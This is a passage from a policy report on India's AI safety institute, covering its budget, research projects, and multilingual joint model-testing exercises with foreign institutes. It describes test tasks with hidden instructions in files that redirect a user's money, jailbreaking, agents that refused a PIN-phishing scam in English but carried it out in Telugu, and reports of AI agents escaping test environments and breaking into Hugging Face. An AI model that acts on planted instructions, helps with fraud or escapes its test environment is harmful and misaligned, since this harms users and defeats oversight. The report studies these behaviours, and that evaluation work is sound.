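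Other Indian bodies could also do technical work with foreign partners, as CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, already has. It co-signed a risk analysis on AI and cybersecurity that the French cybersecurity agency published in February 2025, the same month that Modi launched the institute in Paris. CERT-In's role may have been anything from drafting chapters to approving the final text.

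### ₹20.46 crore over five years

The institute's money comes from the Safe & Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the ministry's breakdown of the five-year budget.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (home-grown models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
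| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (training) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Compute gets 223 times as much money as safety, and overheads and contingency get five times as much as safety. The safety money is roughly $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year, at the exchange rate MeitY used with the committee (₹10,000 crore to about $1.2 billion). Gnani.ai, one of the companies the Mission chose to build Indian models, asked for ₹110 crore in processor grants and funding for a single voice model. Canada's safety institute put C$1 million into one research partnership with its British counterpart.

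The institute shares the ₹20.46 crore with other work. MeitY told the committee that the same part of the Mission would produce 25 Indian tools and frameworks for governing AI. If these took the whole sum, each would get about ₹82 lakh (₹8.2 million), and the institute would get nothing. MeitY gave Parliament the same figure in December 2024, when the institute was still under consultation, so the government had evidently sized this budget for research grants.

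Under the Mission, renting one of the more powerful processors costs an average of ₹150 an hour before any subsidy. At that price, the entire safety allocation would pay for about 1.36 million processor hours. That would keep 31 processors running for five years, with nothing left for salaries, which is too little to support a large testing laboratory.

It could support a modest joint test, though. Running a model on a few thousand questions takes far less computing than training one, and much of the cost of a multilingual test is paying people to write questions and check answers. A university cell might also be able to draw on the Mission's much larger compute budget, since researchers and government bodies are among those eligible for up to 40% off the price of processors. But more processors wouldn't help with models that run only on their developers' servers. The institute would need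 the developers' permission to test those in any depth, and its published mandate gives it no power to demand access.

An allocation is also weak evidence of spending. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, compiled the Mission's yearly figures from the national budget. The whole Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, less than the five-year allocation for safety alone. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. The actual, revised and planned figures for these three years add up to about ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the Mission's five-year total.

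These figures don't show how much went to safety. If safety received its planned 0.2% share each year, it would have got about ₹4 lakh in 2024–25, ₹1.6 crore in 2025–26 and ₹2 crore in 2026–27. The true amounts could be lower, or they could be higher because research grants are quicker to pay out than a large computing programme. Takshashila judges that most spending so far has gone on computing subsidies, with little for the other parts of the Mission. It puts those subsidies at more than ₹1,100 crore, over 85% of it for Indian generative models. Since the Mission's actual and revised spending for its first two years totals only ₹819 crore, the subsidy figure probably includes money the government has promised but not yet paid.

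The cut in 2025–26 also makes it hard to blame the small safety budget on a shortage of funds. The government cut ₹1,200 crore from its planned spending on the Mission that year. Less than 2% of that amount would have doubled the safety allocation for the full five years.

### The eight research projects

The most concrete safety work under the Mission is a set of eight research projects. IndiaAI advertised ten themes, received more than 2,000 responses and chose these eight.

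| Subject | Institutions | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make generative models forget part of what they learned |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Use artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| Bias in healthcare | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in medical AI systems |
| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Make AI for security explainable and protective of privacy |
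| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, IIIT Delhi, TEC | Build machine learning models that preserve privacy |
| Fairness (Nishpaksh) | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Assess how fair an AI model is |
| Governance testing (Track-LLM) | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Assess the transparency and risks of language models |
| Algorithm auditing (ParakhAI) | Civic Data Labs | Build open-source tools for participatory audits |

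TEC, which appears three times, is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. It has written a voluntary standard for checking the fairness of an AI system in three steps: assessing the risk of bias, setting the thresholds it must meet, and testing it against them. A tool such as Nishpaksh could help with the third step, so TEC's involvement gives these projects a plausible route from research into use.

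Most of the list concerns bias and privacy. The harms are real, and Indian researchers know more than most about how they affect people of different castes, languages and regions. None of the titles mentions whether a model can help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or evade its developers' control, which are the risks that the British institute and others test for in frontier models. Machine unlearning comes closest, because the same methods might remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Track-LLM would be the most natural basis for a joint test, since its stated purpose is to assess the risks of large language models.

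When the committee asked for progress on four of the projects, the ministry listed all four but reported a result for only one. The team at IIT Roorkee had developed a first method for balancing a training dataset by "class labels and sensitive attributes". A class label is the answer a model learns to predict, such as whether a bank approved a loan, and a sensitive attribute is something like gender or caste. If past records contain few approved loans for women, a model trained on them may learn to reject women's applications. Balancing the data means adjusting it, for example by adding artificial records, until approvals and refusals are spread more evenly across groups.

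IndiaAI opened a second round of projects in December 2024, covering watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It received 420 applications. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the first eight projects were under way and that officials were evaluating further ones on these themes. Its wording is close to the ministry's earlier replies to the committee, so its report may have been out of date.

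The eight projects predate the institute, and the universities would have received the same grants without it, so the projects aren't evidence that it works. The ministry named all eight in its answer to O'Brien on 20 December 2024, when the institute was still under discussion. In a later reply to the committee, it listed them under the heading "IndiaAI Safety Institute" as support for the institute's objective.

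### Whether India has an institute

The government says the institute is already at work. MeitY counted its launch among the Mission's first-year achievements, and New India Samachar reported that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". But the magazine gives no example of work the institute has finished. It names no director or staff, and neither do the call for partners or the ministry's replies on the institute's status. The officials IndiaAI listed at the January 2025 announcement included the Mission's chief executive and chief operating officer, but nobody with a post at the institute. Applicants with questions about the partnership call had to write to a ministry mailbox labelled for a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, a separate international initiative.

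These documents are short official summaries, so the institute may have staff and unpublished work that none of them mentions. But a completed test would have been an obvious thing to include in a magazine that exists to publicise the government's achievements.

Criticism grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments at several American companies. On 1 October, twenty months after the minister had announced an AI safety institute, the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). According to its summary, such institutes check models for risks and work out better ways to measure them. A caption adds that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for developing countries.

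Ravindran and Joshi (2026) came to a similar view eleven days earlier in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. They call India's guidelines "thoughtfully drawn up" but think the country still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research. About 700 agents from another company's evaluation took part. By their account, that company did not fully understand what had happened until about two months later, after Hugging Face's own disclosure. If the developer was that slow, a government that relied on developers' reports would have learned of the problem even later.

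Others in the industry want something similar, though they disagree about how much power it should have. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) notes that the government has set up the institute to work on testing, standards and evaluation, and quotes two executives who want more. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. Padmanabhuni argues that India needs its own tests even while it mostly uses foreign models, because those models may treat people differently by accent, caste or religion. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would keep rules for model developers voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a model at the frontier or a deployed system causes serious harm. Mangalwedhe's immediate priority, though, is for India to be able to test AI systems independently.

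The government and its critics mostly use the word "institute" for different things. The government means a programme that funds Indian research, writes guidelines and links universities and companies through a hub. India has at least part of that, with a mandate, a call for partners and a small budget. The critics mean a body with permanent staff who test models and report their findings. The government's own descriptions up to March 2026 do not show that India had such a body, and the critics were still asking for one in September.

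The critics' meaning matters more to a foreign partner. Canada's institute could sign an agreement with a programme, but to run a test it would need named people in India who could choose the questions, run the models and defend the results.

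## Joint testing of AI models

To test a model together, two institutes have to get access to it, choose a risk, assemble a test set, run the model, score the answers and agree on a report. India could probably manage most of these steps today for models already on the market. But it doesn't belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members have run three joint tests since November 2024. The participant lists for the two larger tests include no Indian body.

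### The steps of a joint test

The network's first test used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to Korea AISI, South Korea's safety institute. The second, in February 2025, used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Anybody can download these three models, so an Indian university could run them without asking for permission. The third test, in July 2025, added a large closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. India could use a closed model that is already on sale, but it would need the developer's agreement to test one before release. The IndiaAI Safety Institute has no power to demand that agreement.

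Next, the testers choose a risk and decide what counts as failure. One part of the third test dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task for the AI agents. In some, a malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an honest user asks the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. In the rest, an honest request is risky by accident, for example when one of the tweets a user wants to post contains a password. The institutes had to discuss borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. India would need staff, perhaps from its Track-LLM project, who can settle such cases with foreign colleagues.

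The test set had 156 tasks in each language and 132 simulated tools for the agents to use. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Translating them was hard because the testers also had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. The Hindi translators replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, and some mentions of international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant-payment system. They kept some English words because Hindi speakers often mix the two languages. People had to correct much of the machine translation even after several rounds of improvements to its instructions, and India has more to offer in this translation work than in any other step of the testing.

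Running the models took little computing. Singapore's institute ran the main fraud and leak test for everyone on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. The test covered 156 tasks in nine languages on two models, which comes to 2,808 runs. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, but a member could contribute without running anything.

The cybersecurity part of the third test was more demanding. Testers gave two open models hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling that limit produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability. An institute needs engineers to find such faults. India has the processors for this work,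 but its government has not named any engineers at its safety institute.

Both people and AI judges scored the fraud and leak tasks. The better of the two AI judges disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. They often disagreed when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent, but an AI judge sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't completed the harm. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. Tests in Indian languages therefore depend more than most on human speakers, whom India can provide.

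Finally, the partners have to agree on a report. Singapore led the analysis of the fraud and leak tasks, and the institutes wrote chapters on the languages they had handled. The testers hid the models' names, which probably made the report easier to publish. To take part in this step, India would need someone with the authority to approve the wording and put an Indian institution's name on the report. Such people are probably scarcer than the processors or translators needed for a test like this one.

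### Britain's agreements with the United States and Australia

Under a 2024 memorandum between the UK and the US, the two countries' AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* (2024). They also planned to consider exchanging staff, but did not commit to doing so.

Within the year, both countries helped lead the network's first joint test. The exercise matched the promise because the model tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was publicly accessible, although Singapore and Japan also helped lead it. The test was modest, using three standard benchmarks on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Korea AISI lists the need to align methods as one of the main results.

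The two institutes also did more than they had promised. In November 2024 they published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by one on OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests of both models included checks for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On the four-stage scale used for India's promises, the agreement reached "output published" in less than a year.

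Britain's agreement with Australia is much newer. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), dated 25 May, names the UK AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute as partners. They aim to share information on new AI capabilities and good testing practice, do joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the network. The overview does not specify a first test, a date or a budget.

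However, Britain and Australia had already worked together ten months before the signing, when they and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity evaluations in the network's third test. Since the signing, the network has completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice, which members discussed in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI. This fits the memorandum's aim of supporting the network, but all ten members share the credit. A British–Australian test or paper would be better evidence that the memorandum itself had an effect.

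Australia also took part in these tests before it had a working safety institute, which its government described in May 2026 as "currently being established". For the second joint test, in early 2025, Australia relied on researchers from its national science agency's data division, a university and three other organisations, which the Australian Government lists in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). India plans to distribute its institute's work among universities and companies in much the same way, so an unfinished institute can't fully explain why India was absent. The more important difference is probably that Australia was a member of the network and India wasn't.

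### Telugu from Canada, Hindi from Singapore

Canada and Singapore supplied the Indian languages in the network's tests.

| | Second test, February 2025 | Third test, July 2025 (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two open models, as chatbots | One open and one closed model, as agents |
| Languages | Ten | Nine |
| Harms | Privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
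| Size | 699 English prompts, with over 6,000 new translations | 156 tasks and 132 tools per language |
| Telugu supplied by | Canada, with one native speaker | Canada, with one annotator and one reviewer |
| Hindi supplied by | Not tested | Singapore |
| Indian institutions | None | None |

In the second test, safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, and worst against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). One model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. When a prompt asked about a named pupil at Bunkyo High School in Japan, a model garbled the school's name into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and then refused to discuss the pupil on privacy grounds. The Canadian team thought the safest reply to most of the prompts would have been to admit to not understanding Telugu, but the models very rarely did that. Vij and colleagues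 acknowledge that one native speaker both corrected the translations and judged the answers, with nobody to check the work.

In the third test, a "pass" meant that the agent handled the task safely, for example by refusing a malicious request. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. In Hindi the two models together passed about 37% of 312 runs, three points below English. That gap is about nine runs and could easily be chance. In Telugu the larger model's pass rate was about 25 points below its English rate, a gap of roughly 39 of the 156 tasks. Mistranslations may explain part of that gap, but it is too large to be chance alone.

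In one example, the testers asked the agents to pose as customer service staff and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Seah and colleagues report that both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

An Indian institution could have improved these tests by adding a second and third opinion on the Telugu answers, and could also have added Bengali, Marathi or Tamil. The network's members planned to meet during the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which gave them at least one convenient occasion to discuss this. India was still not on the list of members that July.

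Singapore led both multilingual tests, so it would be a natural partner for India. Its summary of the summit, MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists no joint model testing with India. It does list a project with India and Canada to connect institutions that use AI in scientific research, and a second international meeting on AI safety research, which Singapore would host.

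In an earlier exercise, in late 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Participants from nine Asian countries, including India, looked for cultural bias in four language models. This is better evidence of Indian involvement than the Telugu chapters, because people from India helped do the testing. But the exercise doesn't show cooperation between the two states' safety institutes, because the participants were there for their knowledge of their own cultures and languages, and India's institute didn't exist yet.

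### What the New Delhi summit produced

India's own contribution to model testing came through companies. At the summit, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

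Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies agreed to share anonymised evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs. They also made a commitment on testing, agreeing to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures (Construction World, *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*). Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the testing commitment the first of its kind on multilingual evaluation, but note that it isn't binding.

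The commitment includes the companies that control the models, which none of India's agreements with governments had done. But the companies can choose their own tools and methods. If Google tested its model on school questions in Marathi and Meta tested whether its model refuses to help with fraud in Marathi, both would have met the commitment, but nobody could compare the results. The commitment has been signed, so it is at the "announced" stage. It would reach "output published" if a company published results for a named model in a named language, along with the method. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the company would have done the work without the commitment.

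The summit's other testing project is the Trusted AI Commons, the shared repository that Japan and India later mentioned in their joint statement. Governments at the summit recognised its development in their declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, and described the platform as "voluntary and non-binding". *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, says the repository would be spread across several hosts and include methods for red-teaming and auditing.

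The organisers got as far as inviting developers to submit open-source software for measuring AI safety by 31 March 2026. The call came from the OECD, Mozilla, Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute, the online-safety non-profit ROOST and the summit. The OECD would list the chosen tools in its existing catalogue, and they would help shape the "upcoming" Commons. The call puts the Commons at "machinery set up", and arguably at "activity under way". It also brought an Indian initiative and the UK institute together on a project about testing, although collecting tools is different from running a test. In July, Japan and India were still only encouraging institutions to "explore cooperation" through the Commons, which suggests that it had not yet become a routine way to cooperate.

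Officials have also used similar names for different things. Shortly before the summit, Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, promised an "AI commons" that would be a "repository of use cases for AI in key sectors" (Basu, 2026). A library of farming and health applications might be useful, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether a model is dangerous.

If the safety repository works, it would mainly help India by making the early steps of a joint test easier. A university could download a set of fraud tasks, translate them into Kannada and run them on an open model, but it would still need a partner for a joint test.

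### CERT-In's access to Mythos

In 2026 India did gain special access to a frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos. The model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. In April the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. In early June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some of them government agencies, had access.

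Such access is fragile. In the same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody for almost three weeks (Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*). India then said that Washington had promised continued access to AI (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

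On 3 July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said that India was still talking to American officials about joining Glasswing. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "stress-test our systems". This is hard to reconcile with the June report that government agencies already had access. Those agencies may not have included the cybersecurity agency CERT-In, the suspension may have cut them off, or the June sources may have been wrong.

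Meanwhile, India used the models it could get. Krishnan said these could handle 60% to 70% of the planned security testing. Ten days later, IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that CERT-In had set up a "war room" with substitutes that offered 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. The figure is best treated as a rough guess, because Krishnan applied it to the share of testing and IANS to the share of Mythos's capabilities.

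CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos by early November. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes ministry sources who said they would "slowly route anything we want to test" because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

India mainly gained the ability to test its own software. CERT-In could use the same isolated computers to evaluate Mythos itself, for example by planting fifty known flaws in a copy of a tax website and counting how many the model finds, how quickly and at what cost. The sources said CERT-In would begin by studying the model's capabilities and risks, so it may do some evaluation informally.

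That would still differ from the British and American institutes' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which took place before release, when a bad result could have affected the developer's plans. CERT-In got Mythos seven months after the first Glasswing partners. No account of its access mentions an Indian body testing a frontier model before release, though a confidential test might leave no public trace. The arrangement is also between India and an American company, under American export rules, and involves no foreign safety institute. It therefore counts as special access for cybersecurity, but not as a joint test.

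### Language tests as safety tests

There is a good case that multilingual evaluation is itself safety testing, and that the New Delhi commitments therefore count towards India's record. Two agents refused to steal a customer's PIN in English but did it in Telugu, so a tester who used only English would have called them safe. The weakness also matters outside the Telugu-speaking states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, because an attacker anywhere can use a translation app. The network's members agree that evaluations should consider languages and cultures, and UK AISI explains that safeguards may work differently from place to place.

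But many multilingual evaluations measure how effective a model is. MeitY described the companies' second commitment as ensuring the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. A model that gives bad crop advice in Odia is ineffective, and a farmer who follows the advice could lose money. Improving the advice would be worthwhile, but it would not show whether the model helps fraudsters.

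Better performance in a language could make a model more dangerous. In Telugu, the larger agent in the third test started a harmful fraud task but failed to finish it in 36% of cases, compared with 14% in English. Some of those frauds probably failed because the agent worked poorly in Telugu. If its developer improved its Telugu but not its refusals, more of the frauds would succeed. In the February 2025 test, annotators marked many Telugu answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The answers might not be harmless if the model understood the questions.

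A filter may help, but it needs careful testing. The Canadian team ran the Telugu prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that flags harmful requests. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leak prompts, but only 29 of the 79 leak tasks came from malicious users. If the team ran all 79 through the filter, it must have flagged most of the honest requests too, and a bank that installed it would block many of its customers.

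Language also matters less for some of the most serious risks. The hacking part of the third test did not compare languages, because it tested whether a model could break into a computer. Such testing requires realistic networks and skilled engineers, and more Hindi speakers wouldn't make up for a lack of either.

A multilingual evaluation is a safety test if it includes harmful requests and reports how many of them the model carried out. The New Delhi commitments allow companies to run such tests but don't require them to. The network's first joint test didn't meet this standard, since it consisted of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

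## Joint research, data sharing and staff exchange

Joint research is the easiest kind of cooperation for India to start, because two universities can begin without access to a closed model or help from a safety institute. India and its partners have jointly funded research, some of it involving AI. Most of the named AI projects study uses of AI in medicine, telecoms or science, and most of the work on AI's risks began in universities. Data sharing has led to a signed agreement on medical AI. None of the agreements and ministerial statements below names a staff member lent by one safety institute to another.

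### The UK–India AI centre

Britain and India made more technical promises when they launched their Technology Security Initiative in July 2024 than in the anniversary statement a year later. *UK and India Strengthen AI Collaboration Under New Technology Security Initiative* (Werner, 2024) describes the launch promises. The two countries would hold joint challenges to detect bias in AI systems, build a shared platform for developing and testing remedies, and finish with a joint conference. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, would work with leading Indian centres. A joint expert group would write a detailed report on where to cooperate, and the two countries would set up a Centre for Responsible AI.

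The bias work would have fully counted as technical safety cooperation. For example, the organisers could have given British and Indian teams the same loan-approval model and asked them to find which castes, regions or accents it treated unfairly. Both countries could then have tested the fixes on the shared platform.

The promised conference took place in Bengaluru in February 2025, but as a general UK–India conference on AI. In August 2025, Werner added an update on the initiative's first-year results. It lists the conference, telecoms, minerals and "groundwork" for the AI centre, but omits the promised bias challenge, shared platform and expert report. A web search in early December 2026 didn't find the report either. The experts may have written only for ministers, but on this evidence the report still counts only as announced.

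The centre itself made more progress. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, said the two governments had discussed closer work with AI centres. In July the centre was still an aim, according to *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative*. On 22 September a British minister cited the £7 million telecoms programme to Parliament as an example of what the initiative had delivered (*Technology*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records). On 9 October the two prime ministers welcomed the centre's establishment.

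According to the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), the centre promotes responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology (the redesign of living things for practical uses). Of these fields, engineering biology is the most closely related to the risks of frontier models, because safety institutes test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The statement would allow a British–Indian team to study that question or to use AI to design better enzymes.

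The statement gives no budget for the AI centre. The item above it, a telecoms centre, has at least £24 million. *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*, from Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes this as a combined sum for four years, covering the use of AI in telecoms networks and their cybersecurity. That comes to £6 million a year, more than ten times the average yearly allocation for the whole Safe & Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission. Two UKRI bodies launched the telecoms centre with the British technology ministry and India's Department of Telecommunications. UKRI's announcement doesn't mention the AI centre, and a web search in early December 2026 found no call for researchers to apply to it for funding.

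The best evidence that the centre has done something is a statement by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. He told MPs on 28 April 2026 that the two countries had already delivered "several joint AI innovation projects" through it, in areas such as healthcare, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* (2026). The Pioneer's *India-UK tech pact to secure supply chains* also reports a claim that the centre helps the initiative's other sectors adopt AI safely. Ministers who mislead Parliament risk having to correct the record, so some projects probably exist. An outsider would need their titles, partners and results to judge whether any of them studied safety. This report therefore rates the centre "activity under way" on the minister's word.

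Narayan returned to India in December 2026 with a different scheme. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) names four British companies that will trial their products with Indian firms. In the only trial about safety, Disseqt AI will work with CRED, an Indian financial technology company, on ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents. The safety institutes' joint test of agents in 2025 had a similar purpose.

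If the two companies published how often CRED's agents failed and which attacks worked, other banks could use the results. But the companies have commercial reasons not to, since CRED would be revealing its own weaknesses. The pilot is also a project between companies that a government scheme selected, so it wouldn't be evidence that the two governments' testers work together. The Cabinet Office gives no sum for the pilot and doesn't mention the Joint Centre for AI.

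The same announcement launched a hackathon for British and Indian students, with applications due to open in 2027. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment had listed joint hackathons among the ideas under discussion. If this is the same idea, it took more than a year and a half to go from discussion to launch, even though a hackathon is much simpler to arrange than a laboratory.

### Research money from the 2023 memorandum

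An older UK–India agreement has a better record of funding research, though there is little sign that this research includes AI safety. In April 2023 the British and Indian science ministers met in London at the UK–India Science and Innovation Council, which reviews joint research and sets its agenda. It was the council's first meeting since 2018, according to UKRI's *UK and India commit to research and innovation collaboration*. Research Live (2023) reported that Britain put in £16 million of new money, which India matched, and that AI was among the subjects. Chemistry World lists AI and machine learning alongside bio-imaging among the areas to be funded. Its examples of other projects include disease in farmed shrimp and harmful algal blooms.

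UKRI later announced seven joint awards worth £8.9 million on diseases of farm animals, and five worth £8.5 million on earthquakes, landslides and similar hazards in India. The awards show that UK and Indian funders can run a joint competition and pay the winners. Some projects may use machine learning to predict landslides, but that would count as AI safety work only if they studied how the forecasting system fails.

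Narayan and India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, discussed the memorandum's progress at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK's AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026) mentions no AI project among the results, but gives April 2026 as the planned date of the council's next meeting. Odisha Diary's *Dr Jitendra Singh and United Kingdom (UK) Minister Jonathan Reynolds advance India-UK* (2026) reports the council's eighth meeting in October, so the April meeting seems to have been delayed by about six months.

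This council could probably fund AI safety research faster than a new centre could. It already has funders on both sides, rules for sharing costs and experience of choosing projects. If the ministers added a call for proposals on testing language models in Indian languages, universities could apply through a process they know.

### Research that began in universities

Researchers have arranged the most direct joint work on AI risk themselves or through a research network. In September 2024 the network Responsible AI UK and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras brought British and Indian researchers to Neemrana for a "sandpit", a workshop in which people who may never have met devise research projects together. According to the plan in RAi UK (2025), participants were to discuss the problem on the first day, produce ideas and explore the strongest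 on the second, form teams and review each other's plans on the third, and present to a panel on the fourth before submitting final proposals.

Participants spent the four days on how the diverse populations of India and the UK could drive responsible AI. The mentors included specialists in labour, mental health and public policy, so projects on bias or harm to vulnerable users were more likely than projects on whether a model can hack. British public money paid for the network, but the workshop came from the network's partnership with a university centre. A web search in early December 2026 found no list of projects resulting from the workshop. It got as far as teams and draft plans, which counts as "machinery set up".

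The Madras centre has a smaller link with the University of Hull. IIT Madras' *IITM University of Hull partnership collaboration awardees 2024 round* includes an award for visits between the centre's head, Balaraman Ravindran, and two Hull researchers, Koorosh Aslansefat and Bhupesh Mishra. The visits were meant to strengthen the two universities' existing responsible-AI projects. The award names the people on both sides, unlike the announcements about the AI centre. It came from the universities' own partnership, and there is no sign that the researchers needed a memorandum between their governments.

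Imperial College London and Indian institutions do a lot of joint research without an AI agreement. Johns reports in *Imperial strengthens India partnerships at global AI summit* that Imperial academics published 2,150 papers with colleagues at 468 Indian institutions between 2020 and 2025, or about 360 a year across all subjects. Imperial doesn't give the share that concerned AI safety, but 1% would be about 21 papers and 0.1% would be about two. None of the governments' announcements counts joint safety papers either.

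A useful count would record whether each paper measures or reduces a risk from AI, whether its authors work in both countries, and who funded it. The funding would show which papers resulted from state agreements. Suppose researchers in Hull and Madras published a method for detecting caste bias in a chatbot. The governments could fairly claim the paper as a result of the Technology Security Initiative if its acknowledgements listed the UK–India Joint Centre for AI as a funder, but not if they listed only the two universities, since the paper would then have appeared without the initiative.

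Some of these connections predate all the agreements and depend on individual careers. One researcher at the Neemrana workshop did doctoral research in Bangalore and spent four years at a company there before working on responsible AI at Southampton. A count of joint papers would miss this kind of link if both authors had British affiliations by the time they published.

Imperial's own AI projects with India are mainly applications. The largest for which it gives a sum is a £5.3 million project to adapt an AI-based mental health programme for teenage girls in rural India. Another, with the Thapar Institute of Engineering and Technology, will model air pollution in northern India. The mental health project could still produce safety findings if the team measured how often the system gave harmful advice to girls in distress and published the figure. Funders could ask for this at little extra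 cost, because the team already has to check that the programme works.

### Japan, Canada, France and the United States

The most promising research project in India's agreements with other countries comes from a memorandum between IIT Bombay, the BharatGen Technology Foundation, which builds Indian language models, and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The Indian and Japanese prime ministers welcomed the memorandum in July 2026. The partners will work on multilingual models for science, according to ANI's *India and Japan Deepen AI Cooperation Across the Full Tech Stack* (2026). Neither ANI nor the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan gives a budget or a date for a first model.

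Although this project studies applications, it could give India an unusual chance to test a model before release. The Indian and Japanese partners would own the model, so they could let both countries' safety institutes examine it without an American developer's permission. The model would be worth testing because one that helps chemists in Hindi and Japanese might also help someone make a poison. A short joint report on that risk would give the evaluation clause in the prime ministers' statement a concrete output.

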